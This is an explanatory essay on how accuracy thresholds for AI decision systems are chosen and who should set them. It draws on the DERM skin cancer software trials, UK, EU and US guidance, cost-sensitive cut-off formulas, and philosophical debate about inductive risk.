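# Who Decides How Accurate an AI System Must Be

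## What it means for a system to be accurate enough

Many AI systems do one narrow job. They take in a photograph, a loan application or a patient's record and return a yes or a no, or a score that someone later turns into a yes or a no. All of them make mistakes, so before one goes into use, somebody has to decide how many mistakes, and which kinds, are tolerable. Most rules on AI leave that decision open. The European Union's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from the systems it classes as high-risk. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), states that a system drawing inferences about people must be "sufficiently statistically accurate for your purposes". Neither text gives a number, so in most cases the organisation that makes or uses the system picks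 one.

A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market. A deployer, such as a hospital, lender or police force, uses the system in its own work. The provider earns money when the system is judged accurate enough. The deployer has to work with the system's mistakes, and patients, borrowers or suspects bear the consequences.

### Counting right and wrong answers

A yes/no prediction can turn out in four ways. The system can flag a real case (a true positive) or flag someone who is not a case (a false positive, or false alarm). It can clear someone who is not a case (a true negative) or clear a real case (a false negative, or miss). A metric is a formula that turns these outcomes into a score. The simplest is plain accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

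Suppose 10,000 people take a test for an illness that 100 of them have. One system labels everybody healthy. A second system flags 90% of the ill and clears 90% of the healthy.

| | Ill and flagged | Ill and missed | Healthy but flagged | Healthy and cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 99% |
| 90% right on each group | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8,910 | 90% |

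The useless system scores nine points higher. To see why, split accuracy into its parts. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. Prevalence is how common the condition is in the population, here 1%. As *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* sets out, the three combine like this:

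accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

When 1% of people have a disease, a test's overall accuracy depends 99 times as much on its performance on healthy people as on its performance on ill people. Accuracy can also mislead when the event is common. In the ICO's example, 90% of the mail reaching an inbox is spam, so a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine message.

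A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely they are to be ill. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are real cases. In the example it is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%. People often confuse it with sensitivity. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes a blood test that is positive in about 86% of men with prostate cancer. This does not mean that a man with a positive result has an 86% chance of having cancer. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not have the illness.

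Both predictive values change with prevalence. In a clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, the second system catches 1,800 of them and raises 800 false alarms. Its positive predictive value rises from 8% to 69%, even though the software is unchanged.

### Two things called a threshold

Most systems produce a score before they produce an answer, and some metrics judge the score directly. The commonest is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Take two ill people with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They form six pairs of one ill and one healthy person, and the ill person has the higher score in five of the six, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Lenders tend to quote the Gini coefficient, which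 puts the same information on a scale where random scoring gives 0:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

Both scales measure only ranking. Halving all of a model's scores doesn't change its result on either scale, so a bank's model can rank borrowers well and still understate every borrower's chance of default by half.

To turn a score into a yes or a no, someone has to choose a decision cut-off, the score above which the system flags a case. Lowering it catches more cases but raises more false alarms. A trial of DERM, software from the London company Skin Analytics that assesses close-up photographs of skin lesions, shows how large this trade-off is. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) compares DERM with hospital dermatologists who worked from photographs, across 789 lesions, 67 of them cancers. The researchers ran one version of the software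 at three settings, two chosen for the trial and one matching its live use in hospitals at the time. The table shows the live setting and whichever of the two trial settings came closer to the sensitivity the researchers expected of dermatologists, labelled "trial setting". The error counts and plain accuracy were calculated from the trial's results, and the table also includes a system that calls every lesion benign.

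| | Cancers missed (of 67) | False alarms (of 722) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM, trial setting | 6 | 121 | 91.0% | 83.2% | 83.9% |
| DERM, live setting | 4 | 193 | 94.0% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Dermatologists | 2 | 203 | 97.0% | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Always "benign" | 67 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 91.5% |

Moving the cut-off from the trial setting to the live one caught two more cancers and raised 72 more false alarms.

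An acceptance threshold, by contrast, is the level of measured performance that a system must reach before anyone may use it, such as "at least 95% sensitivity for melanoma". Changing it doesn't change the system's answers, only whether the system passes. People call both the cut-off and the acceptance threshold "the threshold", and the confusion matters because an organisation can often meet a fixed acceptance threshold for sensitivity by lowering the cut-off and letting false alarms rise. Either threshold is self-set when the provider or deployer that has to meet it also chooses it.

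### Four choices behind one verdict

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, divide the judgement that a system is accurate enough into four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them against each other, measuring them on data, and setting the acceptance threshold. They call these choices "techno-normative". Each looks like a technical step but also determines which errors count and how much. Their worked example is the detection of melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, and DERM's published results provide figures for it.

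**Selecting metrics.** The paper opens with a claim that an app had "99.8% accuracy". According to the paper, melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system that never found one could score about as well. The app is DERM, and the company's announcement, Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, claimed a "99.8% accuracy rate in ruling out cancer". That sounds like a negative predictive value, though the announcement does not define it.

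The same system can score very differently depending on which measure of accuracy is used. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports on DERM, software that assesses skin lesions, in use at two English hospital trusts. In Birmingham, the earlier of two versions assessed 4,635 lesions with a confirmed diagnosis, of which 140 were melanomas. It labelled 133 of those as melanoma, a sensitivity of 95.0%, and its specificity was 58.8%. Of the lesions it labelled as melanoma, 6.7% were melanoma, and 99.7% of the remaining lesions were not. Overall accuracy, the share of all lesions it classified correctly, works out at 59.9%. An advertiser and a critic could each truthfully quote a different one of these figures. Even the 99.7% needs a baseline for comparison, since declaring every lesion free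 of melanoma would have been right 97.0% of the time.

**Balancing metrics.** Using several metrics avoids relying on just one, but someone then has to weigh them. At the setting used in the trial, DERM missed four more cancers than the dermatologists and raised 82 fewer false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe settling such a comparison by multiplying the penalty for one kind of error by a fixed factor. Here the break-even factor is 82 ÷ 4, or 20.5. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 10 false alarms should therefore prefer the software, while someone who puts the figure at 50 should prefer the dermatologists. The factor is crude because it treats all missed cancers alike, and most of those DERM missed were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. Some ethicists also reject any exchange rate between a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service.

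Ready-made formulas contain such a weighting even if nobody discusses it. The F1 score, a popular average of sensitivity and positive predictive value, is 0.49 for DERM at the trial setting and 0.39 for the dermatologists. A variant that gives sensitivity much more weight (F5) puts the dermatologists ahead, 0.87 to 0.85. An outsider who sees only the final score will struggle to work out the value judgement behind it. Reporting each metric separately is more open, but someone must still weigh the metrics when deciding how strict to be on each.

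Sensitivity and specificity depend heavily on the test set, the cases used to measure the system, which must be separate from the cases it learned from. Introductory accounts such as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treat both measures as generally stable for a given test. *Clinical and technical evidence*, a page from NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and technologies for the National Health Service, describes a melanoma algorithm set to 95% sensitivity. Its specificity was 78.1% on photographs from an iPhone and 45.5% on photographs from a professional-style camera. Clinicians' specificity was 69.9%, so whether the algorithm did better than they did depended on the camera. On only the lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy, the algorithm's specificity fell to 50.6% with the iPhone and 27.6% with the other camera.

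Choosing which cases to count has a similar effect. In a commentary on the hospital results, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) objected that DERM had assessed only about three quarters of the 14,500 cases in the pathway, with no breakdown of why the rest were left out. If the doubtful cases were the ones left out, the results would overstate the software's accuracy. They also objected that the 73.4% specificity reported for the newer version in Birmingham excluded atypical moles, which are among the hardest lesions to tell from melanoma and on which specificity was 40.4%. Thomas and colleagues excluded these moles because they thought a doctor ought to see them, so they counted flagging one as correct. They also published a specificity of 64.8% for telling cancer from non-cancer, with atypical moles counted as non-cancer.

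Some groups barely appear in the data. Among patients with the two darkest skin types, the hospital study had 94 lesions with a final diagnosis, and three of them were cancers or pre-cancers. DERM referred all three correctly, but three cases are too few to estimate sensitivity. The diagnoses that researchers use to score a system can also be unreliable. In the trial by Marsden and colleagues, DERM classified 25 lesions as malignant that the dermatologists had discharged, and nobody followed those lesions up. If any was a cancer, DERM was right about it, but it appears in the table above as a false alarm.

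After the metrics are chosen, weighed and measured, someone still has to decide what result is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that this depends on the system's role. Software that replaces dermatologists' yearly checks on high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologists. Software that supports family doctors seeing the general population might be acceptable with lower performance. Requiring a system to be "as good as a human" leaves open whether the human is average or the best available.

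The DERM trial had this problem. From earlier literature, the researchers expected dermatologists to catch 91.46% of skin cancers, and they tuned the software to match that figure as closely as possible. In the trial, DERM caught 91.0%, but the dermatologists caught 97.0%. With only 67 cancers, the margins of error are wide and the two confidence intervals overlap. For live use, DERM's targets were at least 95% sensitivity for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), an order from the FDA, the US agency that oversees medical devices, requires at least 90% sensitivity on lesions likely to spread, or a clinical justification for less. It sets no number for specificity, which the maker need only justify, and it covers aids for trained physicians rather than triage software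 like DERM.

People who agree on a target can still disagree about whether a system meets it. The Birmingham result for melanoma, 133 out of 140, is exactly 95%, and one more miss would have put it below the target. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 90% to 97.6%, so the software passes if only the measured figure has to reach 95%, but fails if the bottom of the interval must reach it too. The trial included only eight melanomas. Catching seven gives 87.5% and catching all eight gives 100%, so a single lesion decides whether the system meets either a 90% or a 95% target.

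The provider, Skin Analytics, did much of this work. It ran the monitoring programme from which Thomas and colleagues drew their figures, and its employees co-wrote both evaluations, while hospital clinicians helped to design the referral pathways. The company's interest in the outcome does not prove that the test was slanted. The live setting gave up about ten points of specificity to catch more cancers, which a company that cared only about flattering figures would be unlikely to do. But each of the four choices had a defensible alternative that would have made the result for the same software noticeably better or worse. Who should make those choices, and does it matter if the party making them benefits from a pass?

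## The view that deployers should set the threshold

One view is that the deployer should set the threshold, because it knows most about the consequences of mistakes in its own work. A hospital knows how long its biopsy queue is and how many of the patients it refers turn out to have cancer. A company that sells software to fifty hospitals usually doesn't, and neither does a regulator. On this view, the right error rate depends on how serious each kind of error is, how common the condition is locally and how well staff already do the job.

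### Deriving the cut-off from the costs

Suppose a system gives someone a probability p of being a real case. Call the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a missed case C_FN, and let correct answers cost nothing. Flagging this person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Clearing them has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

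(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), the computer scientist Charles Elkan derived this rule in a slightly more general form. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the costs, so doubling both doesn't change it. If a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The ratio can also be calculated from the cut-off. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that he thinks a missed cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

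If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that plain accuracy assumes this equality. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024, and accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, with a share above 50%. A deployer that judges a system by accuracy therefore treats both errors as equally bad, which may not be true in its own work.

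Elkan's example of card fraud shows how much the costs of errors can depend on the deployer. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a genuine one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a genuine one. It should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. If another bank lost $60 on each wrongful refusal because its customers were quicker to leave, its cut-off for the $100 payment would be 34%. Each bank can estimate the cost of a wrongful refusal from its own records, which outsiders rarely see.

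The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the people who score 20% are real cases. Calibration depends on prevalence. If software is calibrated in a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, a patient there who scores 50% has even odds of being ill. In a population where 1% are ill, the odds before any test are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, which is eleven times lower, so the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. Elkan proved the general formula for this correction, which assumes that the software's input data have the same distribution for ill people in both places, and likewise for healthy people. A provider that ships a fixed instruction to flag every score above 50% is therefore setting a different minimum probability of illness in clinics with different prevalence. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) argues more generally that people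 who evaluate a model in advance often don't know how serious each kind of error will be in use, or what mix of cases the model will meet.

### Why one acceptance threshold cannot fit every deployer

Acceptance thresholds have the same problem. Suppose a rule requires 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a tool exactly meets both requirements. Each case it catches is worth 10 units, and each false alarm subtracts 1. The table shows the result per 1,000 people.

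| Prevalence | Cases caught | Value of catches | False alarms | Cost of false alarms | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 90 | 99 of 990 | 99 | −9 |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 180 | 98 of 980 | 98 | +82 |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 900 | 90 of 900 | 90 | +810 |

The tool passes the rule everywhere, but where prevalence is 1% people would be better off without it. It breaks even at a prevalence of about 1.1%. If catching an illness does 10 units of good and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, the tool should flag anyone whose chance of illness exceeds 1/11, or 9.1%. At 1% prevalence, the people it flags have on average an 8.3% chance of being ill, so flagging them does slightly more harm than good. At 10% prevalence, their average chance is 50%.

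A rule strict enough to protect a population with 1% prevalence would deprive one with 10% prevalence of a useful tool. At 1% prevalence and the same sensitivity, the tool needs a specificity of 90.9% to break even. At 10% prevalence, a tool with a specificity of 50% would still gain 450 units, compared with 100 for flagging everybody.

Medical researchers do this sum with a formula called net benefit, where n is the number of people and p_t is the cut-off:

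net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

The last fraction converts false alarms into the same unit as caught cases. Decision curve analysis plots the result over a range of cut-offs, so a hospital can look up the result at the cut-off that matches how it weighs false alarms against missed cases.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the AI Act. They write that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" because the Act's high-risk uses are so varied and the value judgements so difficult. But they warn that the Act's open wording leaves room for misguided choices that may lead to harm, and they want auditors and regulators to examine how organisations make these choices. The Act also places the main responsibility on the provider, which in most cases assesses its own compliance. Deployers must follow the provider's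 instructions and monitor performance.

Their argument rules out a single threshold for every use, but it is compatible with a threshold for one narrow use, such as the FDA's 90% sensitivity requirement for certain skin cancer aids. The prevalence example counts against even a threshold for a single use, because the use is the same and only the population differs.

### Guidance that leaves the level to organisations

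The best-known American guidance takes this approach. It is a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's chapter on risk, says that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. The chapter explains that acceptable risk depends heavily on context, that organisations differ in priorities and resources, and that tolerances change over time. Existing laws and professional guidelines take precedence, but where there are none, "organizations should define reasonable risk tolerance".

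NIST addresses its framework to both providers and deployers, so it doesn't settle which of them should decide. The framework does support the claim that deployers know more about how a system will be used, since developers often have no information about this. But NIST also warns that deployers may not realise their use carries risks the developer never considered, and that developers may not disclose how they measured risk. NIST is now revising the framework, and its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* page lists one of the changes the White House asked for in July 2025, the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

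The UK's ICO comes closer to the pure deployer view. In its audit toolkit, *Statistical accuracy*, it asks for confirmation before launch that a system meets "the organisation's required statistical accuracy level". The organisation writes its target accuracy, error tolerances and minimum success criteria into a test plan. It can run the system in "ghost mode", where the outputs don't affect decisions. Senior managers then sign off the test results. Hiring independent auditors is optional. In its main guidance, the ICO also tells organisations that buy AI to test the seller's claims.

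Deployers have limited freedom to set the threshold. The ICO expects organisations to prioritise avoiding the errors that do people the most serious harm, and a system that is too inaccurate may breach data protection law. The details of these requirements may change. Between March and May, the ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions. Regulations in force since 12 May also require a code of practice on AI (Digital Watch, *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*, 2026). In November, the trade publication Privacy Laws & Business was still describing what to expect from the code (*UK Report November 2026*).

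The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of data-driven technology, wants organisations to have more discretion. In its *Written Evidence Submission on the Accuracy of Training Data and Model Outputs* (2024), a response to the ICO about generative AI, it agreed that the required accuracy depends on the use and that high-stakes uses such as staff appraisals need high accuracy. It argued that developers and deployers should choose the metrics that best suit their data and purpose. It also wanted developers and deployers to have separate duties, because a developer often can't control what a deployer does with its model.

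The think tank opposed an ICO recommendation that deployers give clear information about the statistical accuracy of their applications. It thought users would learn little from such figures and that deployers should explain their safeguards instead, although it did support telling consumers about general accuracy and reliability. This position is in some tension with letting deployers set the threshold, because outsiders can't easily judge a deployer's choice without the figures.

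In *Fair-Enough AI*, law professors Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) offer a different reason for deference. They describe a court choosing between three tools that predict whether defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. One is fairly accurate but overstates the risk more often for Black and male defendants. Another spreads its errors evenly but makes slightly more of them. The third avoids both problems by using more sensitive personal data. They argue that regulators list accuracy, equality and privacy as goals without ranking them, then criticise a system for falling short on any one of them. Where the law sets no priority, they would treat a developer's well-considered compromise as "fair enough".

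The proposal concerns developers, but its reasoning also applies to a court or hospital that has to choose a threshold without a rule. It is a good argument against punishing organisations for breaking a standard nobody set, but it gives no reason to avoid setting one.

### Changing conditions and the comparison with current practice

A fixed threshold can also go out of date. The ICO notes that a system may become less accurate as the population changes or as people adapt to it, and gives the example of a recruitment tool in a field where the required skills change every two years. In the table above, a fall in prevalence from 2% to 1% turns a gain of 82 into a loss of 9, even though sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A deployer that tracks its own cases can notice such a change and respond, whereas a threshold written into a regulation stays the same until someone amends it. A deployer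 that never checks will also have an outdated threshold, so the ICO asks organisations to decide in advance what would trigger retraining, and to monitor more often where a wrong output could do more harm.

Fixed thresholds can also keep out a tool that would improve on current practice. If a clinic's doctors catch 80% of cases, a new tool catches 90% with the same number of false alarms, and the rule requires 95%, the clinic has to stay with its doctors and miss twice as many cases as it would with the tool. This concern underlies the Center for Data Innovation's call not to hold AI to a higher standard than humans. Bambauer and Zarsky similarly ask whether the court's choice should change if judges without any tool are less accurate and more biased.

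The argument works only if deployers know how well their staff perform, and many don't. Even the DERM trial's researchers underestimated how many cancers the dermatologists would catch. The ICO's toolkit suggests running the old and new systems side by side and investigating any significant differences, which would give deployers some evidence from their own cases.

### Whose costs go into the formula

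The cut-off formula minimises whatever losses someone enters into it. The case for letting deployers choose the threshold depends on their bearing those losses, or at least counting them.

A bank that sets its lending threshold by its own profits and losses leaves out the applicant's. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank earns 1 unit from a customer who repays and loses 5 on one who defaults, so it should refuse anyone whose chance of default exceeds 1/6, about 17%. Elkan was explaining how to keep the bank's accounts consistent, so the example doesn't include the applicant's losses. Suppose a reliable applicant loses 2 units by being refused. The combined loss from refusing that applicant is then 3 units instead of 1, and the cut-off rises to 3/8, or 37.5%. The bank would now accept applicants whose chance of default is between 17% and 37.5%, whom it refuses when it counts only its own losses.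 Default can hurt borrowers too, and adding 3 units for that would lower the cut-off to 27%. The bank could not work out either correction from its own profits and losses.

The ICO's example of software that filters CVs has the same structure. When the software wrongly rejects a qualified candidate, the candidate loses a chance of a job and the employer loses a good candidate, but an employer with 200 applications for one post may hardly notice. NIST also observes that the people an AI system harms are not always its users, which fits poorly with defining risk tolerance as a readiness to bear risk. Some regulators look for a check inside the organisation. For example, a framework for bank examiners from the OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, covers "independent challenge" as well as testing.

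In medicine, the deployer may not be the best judge of how much each kind of error matters. A missed prostate cancer can kill, while unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction, and Flores and colleagues note that patients weigh these outcomes differently. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* also allows for different thresholds among patients and clinicians. A hospital that sets one threshold applies one weighting of these harms to all of them. If the person who best knows how much each error matters should choose, the hospital should tell each patient their probability of cancer and let them decide about the biopsy. This wouldn't work for loans or jobs, where almost every applicant would choose a threshold that lets them through.

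A deployer is usually well placed to measure prevalence and current performance in its own workplace. But knowing these facts gives a bank, for example, no special authority to make the value judgement of how much a rejected applicant's loss should count against its own. A regulator could set the cost ratio for a given use and leave each deployer to check calibration and net benefit on its own cases.

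## The view that an independent body should set the threshold

Under this view, a body that gains nothing when a system passes should choose the metric, the test set and the acceptance threshold. A regulator that fixed the cost ratio for lenders or hospitals would already be doing part of this. Supporters can argue that choosing an acceptable error rate is a value judgement about whom to put at risk, that the organisation making the choice does not bear all the harm from its mistakes, and that anyone who picks their own test can get a misleadingly good score without lying.

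### Error rates as value judgements

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the basic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

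Experts who know a model well can still disagree about how much error to accept when it is used in a clinic. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced possible cut-offs for more extensive surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts up to 1.5. The clinicians could not decide between these cut-offs just by collecting more data on the model's accuracy.

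Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, not accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to the people who act on them. Suppose tests leave a small chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains active virus. A doctor might refuse to give it to a child, while a vet would be willing to give it to a monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe once and for all can't serve both of them.

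Applied to AI, Jeffrey's proposal means supplying a calibrated score and letting each deployer choose the cut-off, as Elkan's rule allows. This is a good objection to having an independent body impose one cut-off on everyone. It is a weaker objection to having such a body set the threshold for accepting the software, because someone eventually has to approve or reject it.

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which also takes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

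Heather Douglas gives a more practical answer to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and reached different tumour counts. The seven pathologists in 1990 had a new classification system meant to make the job clearer, but they still had to settle disagreements by majority vote.

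A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxins look safer than they may be, which could harm public health, while one who treats them all as cancers may burden industry with needless regulation. Hiding which rats had received dioxins couldn't fully remove the problem, because the higher doses left visible damage in the liver. The 1990 review led Maine to relax its rules. Because the classification changed, it is hard to say whether the sponsor's interests affected the count, but a regulator who received only the final cancer rates would not have known that they depended on judgment.

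Testing an AI system involves similar choices, such as whether flagging an atypical mole counts as a correct answer or a false alarm. Training a model can involve them too. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, points out that developers train a yes/no classifier by minimising a penalty for its errors, and that the data don't determine how large the penalty for each kind of error should be. A provider can avoid some of these choices by training the model to produce calibrated probabilities and leaving the weighting of errors until later, but it still has to decide which cases to include and whose diagnosis to treat as correct.

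None of this establishes who should make the judgement. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, warns that if values may influence whether scientists accept a result, bias towards a study's funder also becomes legitimate. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, also want to keep social values out of scientific conclusions, because people have no agreed way to settle disputes about values. But they distinguish accepting a scientific claim from deciding what to do about it. Approving a piece of software is a decision to act, so their objection mostly concerns the people who run the test, and someone else could still set the pass mark on the basis of social values.

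Independence alone does not qualify a body to set the threshold. A private laboratory with no stake in the result has no better claim than a hospital to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer caught. Schroeder argues in *Democratic Values* that democratic values are a better foundation for public trust in scientists than openness about their value choices. Rudner's argument therefore supports a regulator that answers to elected politicians, or a panel that includes the people at risk, more than it supports an outside testing company.

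Such a body would have some precedents but no formula to copy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reviews thresholds in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It finds no good general guidance on how to define one and identifies three difficult trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of reducing a risk should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. In medicine, expert panels already recommend cut-offs. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes the 50% cut-off common in machine learning as a mere convention and notes that clinical guideline panels generally recommend a different one. Recommendations on screening for colorectal cancer imply a higher cut-off for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75. An outside body can therefore vary a threshold between groups, which partly answers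 the complaint that one number cannot suit everybody.

### When other people pay for the mistakes

The second argument would hold even if everyone agreed on the value of each outcome. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, all of it to the deployer, while a missed case does 10 units of harm to society, only 2 of which fall on the deployer. The cut-off that minimises total harm is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, but the cut-off that minimises harm to the deployer is 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. The deployer will clear everyone between the two cut-offs, although flagging them would be better for society.

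Take 100 people who each have a 20% chance of being a real case:

| Decision | Expected errors | Cost to the deployer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all 100 | 20 missed cases | 40 | 200 |
| Flag all 100 | 80 false alarms | 80 | 80 |

The deployer saves 40 units by clearing them, and society loses 120. This can happen even when everyone is honest and calculates correctly.

Cut-offs are very sensitive to the cost ratio. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual allocation sequence. The paper sets the cost of a false positive at 1 and raises the cost of a false negative from 0.1 to 9, which lowers the cut-off from 91% to 10%.

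Liability is the standard remedy. If the deployer had to pay victims the other 8 units for every missed case, it would bear all 10 and choose the 9% cut-off without a regulator. But victims often don't know that software missed them, or can't prove it. If only a quarter of them obtain compensation, the deployer's expected loss per missed case is 2 + 8/4, or 4 units, and its cut-off falls only to 20%. Courts would have to award each successful claimant 32 units, four times the 8 units, to bring it down to 9%. Liability should work best when an error comes to light quickly, has an obvious cause and does enough damage to be worth a lawsuit, so it should work badly for a job applicant whom a filter wrongly rejects.

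Liability can also push the cut-off too low. Suppose a hospital is liable for the full harm of each missed cancer, 10 units, but bears only 0.2 units of the harm from each false alarm, because patients bear the rest in anxiety and scars. The best cut-off for the hospital is then 0.2/10.2, or about 2%, and it will send some people for biopsies they shouldn't have.

Reputation and repeat business may give a provider a reason to serve its customers' interests. A lender that loses money on bad loans will complain to the supplier of its scoring model or switch to another. It has little reason to complain about reliable applicants whom the model turned away, since those applicants bear most of the loss. In the example above, a provider that wanted to keep its customer would supply software tuned to 33%. Repeat business protects other people only when harm to them also hurts the customer, as it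 does when a hospital's patients can see its results and go elsewhere.

Banks that estimate their own credit risk have a similar incentive, since lower estimates can reduce the capital they must hold, and there is evidence of bias in those estimates. An independent body avoids the incentive to pass a weak product, but it may still weigh the two kinds of error wrongly, because its officials don't bear all the harm from their errors either. They will tend to be too strict if newspapers blame them for approving a harmful tool and nobody notices the patients whom a rejected tool would have saved.

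### Choosing the best of several tests

A provider can also get a misleading result by running several honest tests and publishing only the best one. Suppose software has a true sensitivity of 85%, and a buyer wants at least 90%. In a test on 100 real cases, the software will catch 85 on average, but the number typically varies by three or four by chance. It will catch 90 or more in about 10% of tests.

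If the provider runs ten independent tests, the chance that all of them fall short is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one reaches 90% is about 65%.

| Independent tests to choose from | Chance that at least one reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The provider can then publish the successful test with every figure correct. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because a team that looks for faults in the data only after a bad result will discard more bad results than good ones. The chances of at least one success are lower if the tests share many patients, because their results then tend to rise and fall together.

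Larger tests remove most of the luck. In tests with 1,000 real cases, software with 85% sensitivity would score 90% or higher less than once in 100,000 tests. But size doesn't help when the tests differ in difficulty. The melanoma algorithm that NICE describes had much higher specificity with one camera than with another, and a provider free to choose the camera could get the higher figure again even in a test of a million photographs.

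An independent body that runs a single test of its own choosing prevents a provider from picking the best of several results. The body also has to limit second attempts, because a provider that can resubmit the same software until it passes regains that advantage.

### When chosen evidence is still informative

A buyer who knows how the provider chose the test can allow for it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) works out when this is enough. In its model, a researcher who wants an evaluator's approval collects k observations and shows the evaluator only the n highest. The evaluator knows this and raises the standard for approval accordingly. The paper compares how well the evaluator decides with these n observations and with n picked at random.

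The answer depends on the shape of the random noise in the results. If the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), selection helps the evaluator. In the example above, a single test result typically varies by about 3.6 percentage points around the true 85%. The best of ten averages about 90% but varies by only about 2 points. A buyer who knows the result is the best of ten can subtract roughly five points and get a more precise estimate than a single random test would give.

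If the noise follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, very high results are more common and selection harms the evaluator, because the best of ten results varies more than a single result. The Gumbel distribution lies between the two. Selection then raises the results without changing their spread, so an informed evaluator neither gains nor loses. In general, when noise is simply added to the true value, the effect of selection depends on the reverse hazard rate, f(x)/F(x), where f(x) is the probability density of the noise at x and F(x) is the probability that the noise is no higher than x. Selection helps if the logarithm of this ratio is concave and harms if it is convex.

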